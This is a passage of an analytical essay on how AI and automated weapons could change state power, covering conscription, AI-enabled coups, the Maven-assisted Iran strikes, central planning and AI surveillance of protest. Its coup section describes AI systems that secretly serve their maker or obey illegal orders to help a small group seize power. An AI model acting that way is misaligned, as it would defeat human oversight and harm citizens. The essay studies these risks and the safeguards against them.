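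Britain stopped calling men up in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973. Their armies shrank, but neither country took the vote away from anyone as a result, and the number of democracies in the world rose for most of the next thirty years. Some material concessions proved easier to reverse. Mass wars had helped bring in steep taxes on the rich, and the top rate of US income tax fell from 70 per cent in 1980 to 28 per cent in 1988. These cases are an imperfect test of the effects of automated force, because governments still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers, and their smaller armies still consisted of people.

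The drone war in Ukraine has not made soldiers unnecessary either. Russia called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, and in January 2025 President Zelensky put Ukraine's armed forces at 880,000. Drones find and kill many soldiers, but people still have to hold ground, bring up supplies and fly most of the drones. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. Russia has also relied on mercenaries, prisoners and men from its outlying regions. James attributes this to Putin's view that the people of Moscow and St Petersburg are unsuited to war. It may also have spared the government protests in its two largest cities, and a leader with enough reliable robots would not have to choose which groups to send to war.

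Readers of the essay disagreed about whether robots could hold territory. One argued that occupying a country means persuading people to accept a government, and that robots are no better at this than riflemen. A hostile population can sabotage mines, power lines and factories for years. The reply was that a government needs nobody's acceptance if it wants only the mines and has robots to guard and work them. The first reader answered that no number of robots could protect the mines unless their owner was willing to kill or drive out the people living nearby. If the first reader is right, automated force removes the need for legitimacy only for rulers willing to do this, as some past rulers have been.

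Another reader thought that the skill of the best soldiers mattered more than an army's size. Athens depended on trained rowers from the poorer classes to power its warships, and these men could vote. If wars come to depend on cheap drones and the young engineers who fly them, governments will have to keep those engineers loyal. If wars depend instead on the most powerful AI models, a government may need to please only a few company leaders and their engineers.

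### A strong state with less use for a nation

If large armies gave rulers a reason to build nations, automated armies would remove it. In Alesina and colleagues' model, a ruler who needs only a small army pays the soldiers, spends nothing on nation-building, and doesn't care whether the population shares a language or a history. A ruler with autonomous weapons would be in much the same position, with even fewer soldiers to pay.

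Such a ruler could govern many peoples without trying to turn them into one, as the Habsburgs and the Ottomans did for centuries, but with much more power to tax and police them. AI would then strengthen the state and weaken the nation, contrary to the common expectation that it will favour both statism and nationalism. Minorities might gain. In the late nineteenth century French schools punished children for speaking Breton, and a government that didn't need Breton soldiers would have had less reason to care what language Bretons spoke. Poorer citizens might lose, because a sense of common nationhood has been one of the main arguments for taxing the rich to pay for schools and hospitals for the poor.

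Onorato and colleagues' results give this some indirect support. They use literacy as a rough measure of nationalism, reasoning that states teach national loyalty in school. Literacy on its own had no clear effect on army size, but it was associated with larger armies in countries with a lot of railway track. National feeling apparently added to a state's military strength only when the state could field a mass army. If so, it should add less once machines replace soldiers.

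Nationalism might grow more hostile during the transition to automated armies, before rulers lost interest in it. A half-automated army would still need many willing soldiers, perhaps while the government was losing revenue from wage taxes. Alesina and colleagues' model implies that a government in that position would cut public services and stir up hatred of foreigners instead.

Rulers also promote national feeling for reasons other than winning wars. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which can afford to hire foreign soldiers and buy the best weapons, both introduced compulsory service for male citizens in 2014, partly to strengthen national identity. *Nation-Building and Education* (Alesina, Giuliano and Reich, 2021) finds in another model that the threat of democracy gives rulers the strongest incentive to make their people more alike, because an elite that may soon answer to voters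 wants them to share its preferences. AI would remove this motive only if it also removed the threat of democracy.

Citizens can become nationalists without a government's encouragement. The United States has had no draft since 1973, yet nationalism was prominent in its politics in the 2010s and 2020s. Automated armies would give governments less reason to promote national loyalty, but schools, languages and public holidays would sustain it for a long time.

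### Soldiers and officials who refuse

The philosopher David Hume observed in 1741 that a tyrant may drive his subjects like animals but has to lead his own guards by their opinions. Even a hated government needs the people who carry its weapons to see it as legitimate. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted the elite Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

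Refusing an order doesn't always stop it from being carried out. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the army sent them in under other officers. In 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than do it, and the next official in line carried out the order. But the resignations caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office within a year.

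Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check, even in established democracies. They describe three ways in which it could help a small group seize power:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person.
- The head of an AI company could build systems that appear to serve the government but secretly serve their maker.
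- A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or break into military networks.

A leader could reach the first position without planning a coup. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a government hurriedly buys military robots because a rival power seems threatening. The president insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody settles which takes priority, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. The president wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from stepping in.

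After the coup, strikes and civil disobedience would do little if AI could also do the strikers' work. The ruler could even use AI to replace the people who had helped in the coup. Such a ruler would have nearly complete power and would not need anyone, including the guards, to consider it legitimate.

All this assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in strategy, weapons design and cyber attack, together with robots that can fully replace soldiers. Davidson and colleagues argue that a seizure of power would do so much harm that governments should prepare for it, though they make no claim about how many leaders would attempt one if they could.

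### Rules for armed machines

Davidson and colleagues propose that military and government AI should follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through human officers, each in charge of a small group of machines, or large operations could require the agreement of several officials, perhaps with a court able to veto the operation. Governments should buy military AI from several independent suppliers, so that one disloyal supplier could not control the whole force. AI in the civil service should not serve a party's interests. More tentatively, they suggest banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers, who could refuse, would deal with an uprising.

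In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard consider whether a military robot should refuse an order that is clearly unlawful. A machine might refuse such an order more reliably than a frightened young conscript. In 1968 American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, and few of those present refused to take part.

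Soldiers each decide whether to obey an unlawful order, while copies of one AI system are likely to all make the same decision. The whole force will refuse if the system's makers get its rules right, but obey if they get them wrong or a leader has the rules changed. The hardest case is a constitutional crisis in which president, parliament and courts disagree about what the law is. Davidson and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what an AI system should do then. They also accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but couldn't remove all of them alone. For example, a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. They add that some leaders might consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, which safeguards could prevent.

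### Maven in the Iran war

The US military's AI in 2026 speeds up decisions without replacing the people who make them. Palantir's Maven Smart System lets staff plan strikes in a single program and, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cuts hours or days of work to minutes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude model was part of the system and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran.

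The pace of the strikes is well established. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or more than one every minute and a half. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

On the first day, 28 February, a missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab. Estimates of the dead range from about 120 children to the 168 children and 14 adults counted by Iranian state media. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, but a fence had separated the two since at least 2016. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it a military target. According to The Decoder, an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier,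 but the note never reached the strike's planners because their computer systems were not connected.

Accounts differ on how far AI was to blame for the Minab strike. Semafor's sources blame people and old data. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site, but adds that the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. According to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), an unreleased Pentagon review cites outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian deaths, and reliance on Palantir's system. These explanations are compatible, because a person can approve every strike and still have no time to check whether the data are out of date.

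The argument about refusal depends on people knowing what they are doing. An officer can't object to bombing a school if the screen shows the target as a naval base. Software that lets fewer people approve more strikes also weakens refusal as a check on force, long before robots replace soldiers.

The government still had to answer to voters for the war, however. The United States fought mostly from the air and without a draft, and nine months later Iran was still attacking US forces and shipping. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken the speed and number of strikes for victory. Public support kept falling, and President Trump and Vice President Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's defeat in the November elections.

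## Central administration and economic planning

In the Minab case, an analyst's warning never reached the people who needed it. Large organisations often lose information in this way, which is one reason rulers have never controlled their countries as closely as they wished. Officials shorten reports before passing them up and may leave out whatever makes them look bad. Subordinates misunderstand orders or bend them to suit themselves. If AI prevented most of these failures, a central government could run far more of a country's affairs, perhaps including its economy.

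### Loss of control in large hierarchies

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, described the loss of control in a hierarchy by the fraction of a superior's intention that each layer passes on to the next. Suppose an organisation has five layers of supervision and every manager supervises eight people, so that there are 8⁵, or 32,768, workers at the bottom. If each layer passes on 90% of what its superiors intended, the workers carry out 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the original intention. If each layer passes on 99%, they carry out 95%.

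The loss limits how far an organisation can usefully grow. If each extra layer cuts useful output per worker by 10%, adding one multiplies the number of workers by 8 but their total useful output by only 7.2, and the organisation still has to pay all of them. At some size, another layer costs more than its extra output is worth.

AI could also reduce the number of management layers. If a manager with AI tools could supervise about 180 people, two layers would be enough for roughly the same workforce, and 81 percent of the original intention would be preserved even if 10 percent were still lost at each layer.

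Calvo et al. found that loss of control may limit an organisation's size if employees know when someone is checking their work, but not if they can't tell. Software that might be checking at any moment would therefore help a very large organisation even if all its staff were human.

### Copies of one AI

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) gives a reason to expect that an organisation staffed by AI would have much smaller losses from unreliable information. People in an organisation want different things, so they can't rely on each other to be honest. For example, a department head who wants a bigger budget will overstate costs. Copies of one AI would have the same or nearly the same values, so they could ask each other for the truth.

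Dai applies this to whole economies. Suppose a monopolist sells a part for $50 that costs $10 to make. A buyer who would pay $30 goes without, although both sides could gain from a sale. The monopolist can't offer that buyer a lower price, because every other buyer would then claim they could pay only $30. If copies of one AI ran both the seller and its customers, they would report their true values and the sale would go ahead. Dai concludes that a single AI controlling all resources would be the most efficient way to run an economy. Its divisions could keep separate accounts and charge each other efficient prices.

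Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, found much of this convincing but doubted that shared values would solve everything. In Shah's experience, the main difficulty in large companies was that the overall plan was too big and complicated to understand. Copies of an AI would still have to explain a plan of that size to each other. A division with a monopoly in its field also has no competitor to show that it is doing badly. Dai was somewhat unsure how much of the inefficiency of large organisations comes from conflicting values.

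Shah expected competition law to restrain companies, and worried more about a government that grew in this way after its people had lost control of it. Bullock and colleagues suggest that a whole agency in such a government could be one vast AI system that deploys copies of itself as needed. They warn that very few people would make the decisions unless the system's designers deliberately build in input from others.

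Some people in government want AI to strengthen central control. *AI as Social Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, quotes a 2025 piece by Dean Ball, who later drafted much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball wrote that a chief executive's commands get distorted at each level of a company, whereas millions of AI agents would do as they were told. He connected this with the theory of the "unitary executive", which holds that the president personally controls all executive power.

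Farrell and Shalizi object that officials do much more than pass on orders. A leader's goals often conflict, and orders don't specify which should take priority. The Work Projects Administration, a Depression-era American agency, had to choose between helping the unemployed at once and stimulating the wider economy, and no calculation could settle the trade-off. Officials at every level make such choices, partly by adjusting to one another. Williamson's model leaves out these choices because it assumes that the people at the top start with a complete intention. AI agents could fill the gaps in an order as human officials do, but their choices would depend on how someone had trained them, and the leader might never hear of those choices.

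### The socialist calculation debate

Economists have argued for a century about whether a government could plan a whole economy. According to Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, the debate began in Vienna after the First World War, when Otto Neurath argued that the war had proved central planning feasible and that money might become unnecessary. Ludwig von Mises replied in 1920 that a state that owned every mine and factory would have no real prices for them, because nobody would buy or sell them. Without prices, a planner who could make cable from either copper or aluminium wouldn't know which cost society less.

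In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that a planning board could set prices. It would raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything left unsold, much as a market does. In a 1967 essay, Lange added that a computer could solve the equations for these prices in under a second, and he called the market a computing device of the pre-electronic age.

Friedrich Hayek had already raised a different problem in 1945, arguing that much of the knowledge an economy needs is local and soon out of date, such as which lorry is about to make a journey half empty. Some of it is also tacit, meaning people use it but cannot put it into words. The ability to solve any equation would not help a planning board if nobody could supply the numbers.

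*The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) recounts how the collapse of communism discredited planning for a generation. Abundant data has since revived interest in it. Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, predicted in 2016 that the planned economy would grow because access to all kinds of data might let people find the market's invisible hand. Feng Xiang, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued in 2018 that AI could make a planned economy achievable and that the public should own the AI. The Financial Times columnist Martin Sandbu has since asked whether AI undermines the strongest argument against central planning, according to APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026).

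The economist Peter Boettke has replied to such proposals several times. In *Markets and Machines*, he and Giguère argue that even AI can't fill the gaps in a planner's information, because people keep discovering new things through markets.

### What more computing power can answer

AI does answer part of Hayek's argument. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, point out that a shopkeeper once knew local customers' tastes better than any distant executive did, whereas Walmart's headquarters can now learn them from sales data. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. If only the managers can hold the local knowledge, they should own the cafés, since owners have more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. If AI can record that knowledge and send it to headquarters, central ownership is certain to be better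 when

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which running the cafés together multiplies the value of extra effort, and α is the share of that value a manager could obtain without headquarters. Central ownership is better when λ exceeds 1.6 if α is 0.2, and when λ exceeds 3.4 if α is 0.8.

A second version of the model limits how many cafés headquarters can track. With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, central control is favoured only if λ is above about 2.4 when headquarters can track 50 cafés, or above about 1.2 when it can track all of them. AI that processes more reports at once would therefore favour central control even if it revealed no hidden information.

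Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this in American retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. The four largest retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent today, though other causes, such as mergers, may explain part of the rise. Walmart and Mrs. Fields also planned inside a market, where they could see what competitors charged and could lose customers to them. Their success shows that one organisation can coordinate thousands of shops, which is a much smaller task than deciding what a whole country should produce.

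Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions would stay local. AI has less data to learn from in rare situations, some responses are needed faster than a distant computer can give them, and people may insist on a human judge or doctor. They expect these cases to cover a shrinking part of the economy.

### What more computing power cannot answer

More computing power does not remove people's incentives to give a central planner false information. Soviet factory managers hid spare capacity because a good year brought a higher target for the next one, and faster computers would still have relied on their false figures. AI managers with no bonuses or careers might report honestly, as Dai expects, but the public would still have reasons to mislead the planner. Patients who want an earlier operation may exaggerate their pain, and families who want a larger flat may exaggerate their need.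 Prices limit this because people have to give something up for what they ask for, but prices also favour those with more money.

Mises's objection also still applies. In the Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous Debunking the AI Can Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem Nonsense* (2026), the economist Saifedean Ammous argues that planners lack property rights, not knowledge, and that nobody can calculate real profits and losses unless an owner bears them. This is a serious problem for a government that wants to plan the whole economy. It matters less for one that plans a few industries, because it can take prices from the rest of the economy or from world markets.

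Some knowledge may not exist until someone acts in a market. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of the Walkman. Sony's surveys suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979. People wanted it partly because it existed, so no data from before the launch could have revealed the demand.

An AI planner could also run experiments, such as releasing a thousand new products in small numbers to see which ones sold. But it would choose the experiments, and anyone whose idea it rejected would have no one else to take it to. In a market, inventors whom one company turns away can try another or start their own. The Walkman example is therefore better evidence against having only one planner than against using AI to plan.

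The AI company Thinking Machines has sided with Hayek. In a Wall Street Journal report quoted by DBx (2026) on the economics blog Café Hayek, the company describes productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting" and privately held, and says that a centralised intelligence would face the same difficulty as a central planner. The company has a commercial interest in this view, since it sells tools that let customers train their own models.

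Advanced AI could make planning work much better for electricity, rail freight, medical supplies and other goods whose uses people already know. The case is much weaker for new products and for anything whose value people have reason to misreport.

### OGAS and Cybersyn

Two socialist governments considered using computers to run their economies. In 1962 the Soviet mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed a national computer network, later called OGAS. It would have connected a main centre in Moscow to about 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. The CIA was worried enough to set up a task force.

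The Soviet Union never built the full OGAS network. Cosmos Institute puts its cost at more than a trillion dollars in today's money, and Soviet leaders didn't believe Glushkov's promise that it would pay for itself several times over. The finance minister opposed it, and ministries were reluctant to share their figures. In 1970 the leadership approved a much weaker programme, under which ministries and factories kept installing separate systems, many of them incompatible. Politics was the main obstacle, but the computers of the time were also primitive and expensive, which made the project easy to reject.

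In a 2025 IMF article, Carl Benedikt Frey describes a similar failure at Zelenograd, the Soviet answer to Silicon Valley. The Soviet Union had plenty of scientific talent, but officials in Moscow directed all the work, while Californian engineers moved between start-ups that tried many things at once.

In 1971 Salvador Allende's government in Chile asked the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help it run the companies it was taking into state ownership. The project, Cybersyn, linked factories to Santiago by telex, a network of machines for sending typed messages. Software on a mainframe computer checked each factory's output for unusual changes. Managers had time to solve a problem themselves before the system alerted anyone above them, so Beer's design left more decisions to the factories than most central plans did. The team also built a prototype control room and an early model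 of the economy. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, the government used the telex network to find out which roads were open and to direct the trucks it still had.

The military coup of September 1973 ended Cybersyn, which had shown that fast communication helps a government in an emergency but had never planned an economy. OGAS shows that even a dictatorship may be unable to make its own ministries share information, but neither project shows whether computers can replace markets.

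### Legibility

A government can't plan an economy or collect taxes without information about people and property. The political scientist James C. Scott used the word legibility for the degree to which a state can see, record and measure the people and things it governs. Permanent surnames, land registers and standard weights made societies more legible. They also made it easier to conscript and tax people, and so increased what Mann called infrastructural power.

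Scott warned that states often simplify the world to make it easier to count, and damage it by doing so. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, German foresters replaced mixed woods with straight rows of spruce. The first crop was excellent, but later ones grew poorly because the foresters had removed the plants and animals that kept the soil healthy. AI could reduce the need for such simplification, because a forestry office that could identify every tree from photographs would not need to plant them in rows to count them.

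Bullock and colleagues expect AI to make society much more legible, but they also expect people to use it to hide, a contest they call a legibility arms race. AI could help people set up complicated financial structures or false identities, and billions of AI agents acting for their users could produce more activity than any office can follow. Similarly, electronic payments made ordinary transactions easier to trace, while cryptocurrencies gave money launderers new methods.

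Laws may also become harsher in practice when officials can see every breach. Many drivers roll through a stop sign at an empty junction, and the police usually ignore it. In 2022 the American road safety regulator made Tesla recall driving software that had learned the habit from human drivers. Bullock and colleagues fear that enforcing every law this strictly would be oppressive, though it might also push legislators to repeal bad laws.

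A state can be fairer when it understands more about its citizens' affairs. In the United States, tax authorities have often audited poor families who claim a tax credit for low earners, partly because their simple returns suit crude automated checks. AI that understands complicated returns could help the authorities shift more of these audits to the rich.

But AI summaries have blind spots too. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes that statistical models do well in common situations by sacrificing accuracy in rare ones, and may not flag unusual cases. For example, a widow with an odd pension history could get a wrong decision from a system that is right about almost everyone else.

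### The autocrat's information problem

The main objection to AI planning under a dictatorship is that fear makes the data unreliable. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue that AI distorts autocrats' decisions and makes them more dangerous. People who fear punishment keep their complaints to themselves, censors delete many of the complaints that people do make, and officials report success. An AI system that learns from the remaining data will tend to find that the government's policies work. Its advice then supports continuing those policies, and the data on their results is distorted in the same way.

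During China's Great Leap Forward, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain on the basis of their reports, and more than 30 million people starved. In recent decades China's leaders have judged provincial officials partly by economic growth, which has encouraged officials to inflate the growth figures. Farrell and Shalizi expect such manipulation to continue if leaders ask AI for reports on their subordinates. An official could have staff write documents that would make the AI's report more favourable.

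Governments can use satellite images to estimate harvests and electricity meters to check whether factories are running, without relying on reports from frightened people. Good satellite images might have saved many lives during China's famine in 1959, if Mao had believed them. AI could therefore greatly help a dictator track grain or steel production, but it would help less with finding out what people think of the government. Surveillance of dissent is limited too, because repression prevents much of the behaviour from which software would learn to predict unrest.

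Dictators also choose poor advisers. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* presents a model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression makes a ruler safer for the moment but worsens the consequences of losing power later. The ruler therefore values loyalty more than competence, which makes serious mistakes more likely.

An AI adviser could be highly competent without becoming a dictator's rival. That would be a large gain for dictators, but only for those willing to let the adviser contradict them. Developers have already trained Chinese models such as DeepSeek to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre. A ruler could keep an uncensored model for private use, though its training data would still come partly from a censored society.

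Democratic governments deceive themselves too, but newspapers, courts and opposition parties make it harder for them to keep doing so. AI may therefore improve central administration most in countries where people can safely report bad news. This would be consistent with Acemoglu and Robinson's claim that the most capable states are those in the "narrow corridor", where state and society balance each other's power.

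### How fast governments could change

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will transform society over decades because organisations adopt new technology slowly. Narayanan compares AI with electricity in factories. The first owners to install electric motors often just replaced the steam engine and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories and reorganised the work around many small motors.

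Governments have even more to rearrange, including laws, budgets and the duties of each office. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that adopted AI to detect fraud. The AI identified fake firms, and inspectors confirmed that they did not exist, but the department was slow to act because it had no clear procedure for doing so.

Governments that try to skip this work can do harm. DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the US federal government in 2025, applied AI to many administrative tasks, often very badly, according to Farrell and Shalizi. When one of them asked a person close to the project whether firing so many experts would weaken national security, the person replied that human-level AI would arrive in 2026 and make most of the jobs unnecessary anyway.

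*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI can have gradual effects at first without being an ordinary technology, since a slow transformation can still be unlike any earlier one. Advanced AI could also do some of the reorganising by connecting old databases, rewriting manuals and drafting the missing procedures, but it couldn't make a minister give up a budget or a parliament change a law. These obstacles will probably delay central planning by years in most countries, and by less where one party controls both the ministries and the legislature.

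### Planning as an argument for the state

Planning that visibly worked would strengthen statism as an ideology. Dai recalls that many people in the West supported central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to outperform their own. Even Paul Samuelson, in his standard American economics textbook, suggested in 1961 that Soviet output might overtake that of the United States as early as 1984. If a country that used AI to plan its economy grew faster than its rivals for ten years, political parties in other countries would propose copying it. Dai also calls the Soviet case a cautionary tale, because many intellectuals had favoured planning on theory alone, before there were any results.

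Private companies could also strengthen the case for state ownership. Cosmos Institute notes that Marxist economists already describe Walmart and Amazon as planned economies. If a few companies used AI to run whole industries without much competition, voters might ask why the public should not own them. Supporters of state ownership could then cite the companies' success, even without an example of successful government planning.

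But efficient planning would answer only one of Hayek's arguments. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he also argued that planners must decide whose wants come first. Someone would still have to decide whether steel should go to hospitals or tanks, however well AI calculated the cost of each. Hayek also argued that people who depend on the state for their jobs find it hard to oppose it.

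## Surveillance and the suppression of protest

People who dislike a government often wait to see what others do before they oppose it, because the police can easily arrest a lone protester, while someone in a crowd of 100,000 is fairly safe. A protest can therefore grow very fast or fail at the start, and a government that can find the people who would start one may not need to do much about anyone else.

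### How a protest grows

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must join a riot before that person will. In a crowd of 100 people, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

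Removing the person with threshold 1 ends the riot after one person breaks a window, because nobody is willing to be the second rioter. (Granovetter instead replaced this person with someone whose threshold was 2, which has the same effect.) He noted that newspapers would blame the big riot on a crowd of radicals and the broken window on one troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

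The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where r(t) is the share of people rioting at time t and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are x or lower. If 30 per cent are already rioting and 45 per cent have thresholds of 30 per cent or less, 45 per cent will riot at the next step. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Strikes and peaceful protests can spread in the same way.

### Hidden opposition

In September 1977 a CIA study found Iran to be an island of stability. The Shah fled 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Timur Kuran, 1989) explained such surprises by distinguishing people's private preferences from those they show in public.

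In Kuran's model, x is a person's private preference, from 0 for complete support of the government to 1 for complete support of the opposition. The person publicly sides with the opposition when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Here S is the share of the population, weighted by influence, that the person expects to side with the opposition. F and f are what the person gains from being known to support the opposition and the government, respectively, and each rises with that side's support. N is the satisfaction of being honest about one's views.

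With the simplest choice of functions, the condition for joining the opposition reduces to x + S > 1, where x is a person's private preference for the opposition and S is the share of people they expect to join it. When everyone's private preference is 0.9, all of them join if they expect more than 10 per cent of people to do so. If they expect only 5 per cent, nobody joins, and a government that everyone hates has complete public support. A small event that raises that expectation above 10 per cent can then bring the government down in weeks.

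Surveillance makes open opposition riskier. If the condition becomes x + S > 1.2, the same people will wait until they expect 30 per cent to join. They behave more obediently, which makes the government safer from protest, but they do not consider it more legitimate. Their x has not changed, and it may rise if they resent being watched.

### Finding the people who start protests

Granovetter's example is fragile because a single gap in the thresholds stops the riot. Suppose instead that five of the 100 people would protest alone and the other 95 each have a different threshold, from 1 to 95. If the police detain five people at random, about 79 of the remaining 95 still protest on average. If they detain the five who would protest alone, nobody protests. If they detain the five with thresholds 1 to 5, only the five who would protest alone still protest.

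To pick out these few people, a government has to know a lot about everyone, which used to take a huge staff. The economist Lionel Page estimates in *AI and democracy* (2026) that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants towards the end, or one for every 60 inhabitants. Page argues that AI would let a state assign an agent to watch every citizen at a fraction of the cost.

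A rough calculation supports this. Suppose software reads 10,000 words a day for each of 16 million people, at 20 cents per million words, a plausible price for a small language model. This would cost about $12 million a year. Paying 90,000 employees even $10,000 a year each would cost $900 million. The government would still need access to the messages, and staff or further software to act on what it found.

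False alarms are a bigger problem than cost. Suppose one person in 10,000 would organise a protest, and software correctly classifies 99 per cent of organisers and 99 per cent of everyone else. Among 16 million people it would flag nearly 1,600 organisers and about 160,000 others. More careful checks by better AI could shorten the list, but a government that arrested everyone on it would make many enemies. Arresting the right people can also backfire. In early 2011 Syrian security forces detained and tortured boys in the city of Deraa for writing anti-government slogans on walls, and the protests that followed spread across the country.

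Face recognition can also make large protests less safe. In Granovetter's model, people join a big crowd more readily because each person is less likely to be caught. If cameras can identify everyone afterwards, a large crowd gives less protection and thresholds rise. In the example of the square, if every threshold rose by one, nobody would be willing to begin.

### Face recognition in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on whether such technology works. It combines 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts, from which it identifies 28,023 between public security agencies and face-recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

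Prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, bought more of this technology after unrest. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of how much prefectures and quarters typically differ) was followed by about 0.2 standard deviations more purchases in the next quarter. Unrest and purchases could still have a common cause, such as rapid economic growth. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to estimate the effect of unrest, since a thunderstorm can keep people at home but gives the police no obvious reason to buy software. A statistical procedure chose from 18 weather measures, combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Unrest predicted partly from the weather had a larger effect on purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

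It is harder to establish whether the purchases reduced unrest, because the places with the most unrest buy the most AI. Beraja and colleagues asked whether weather that usually brings people out to protest had less effect where the police already had more AI. One standard deviation more AI reduced the effect by about a quarter, and AI combined with high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half, while cameras alone did not reduce it. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, made no clear difference, which counts against the explanation that modern, well-run prefectures simply have less unrest.

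This second result is weaker than the first. In some versions of the analysis, the estimate for AI alone narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level, and prefectures chose how much AI to buy. Beraja and colleagues attribute part of China's capacity to coerce people to AI, but they don't credit it with most of the country's political stability.

In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions despite surveillance cameras. The police later traced some of them through their phones, which helped the government punish people. The government still made a concession, dropping most of the restrictions within weeks.

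Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, which left fewer people who could refuse an order. More of the new recruits did desk work.

Demand from the police also helped the companies. Within two years of its first public security contract after local unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About half of these were for commercial customers. Firms that won such contracts were also three times as likely to start exporting. Police data probably helped, because a company can use what it learns from millions of faces to build products for shops and offices. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that other AI firms suffered. Most of the new products were modest improvements, but the result weakens the common argument that repression must hold back a country's technology.

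### Exports of surveillance AI

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China had the most, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Relative to their purchases of other advanced technology, such as robots, autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI than established democracies did. They were especially likely to buy it from China.

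In absolute numbers, however, established democracies were the bigger customers.

| Average number of import deals per country | Established democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance technology from China in years of unrest. Their purchases had not been rising beforehand, which suggests that the unrest prompted the increase. The purchases also coincided with declines in the quality of political institutions. The technology may not have caused these declines, because a government that has decided to crack down may buy cameras and weaken the courts at the same time.

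### What the Stasi left behind

The history of the Stasi can show how prolonged surveillance affects a society. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) used Stasi records to calculate the share of each county's population who were informers in the 1980s. The share averaged 0.38 per cent and ranged from 0.12 to 1.03 per cent. Informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues.

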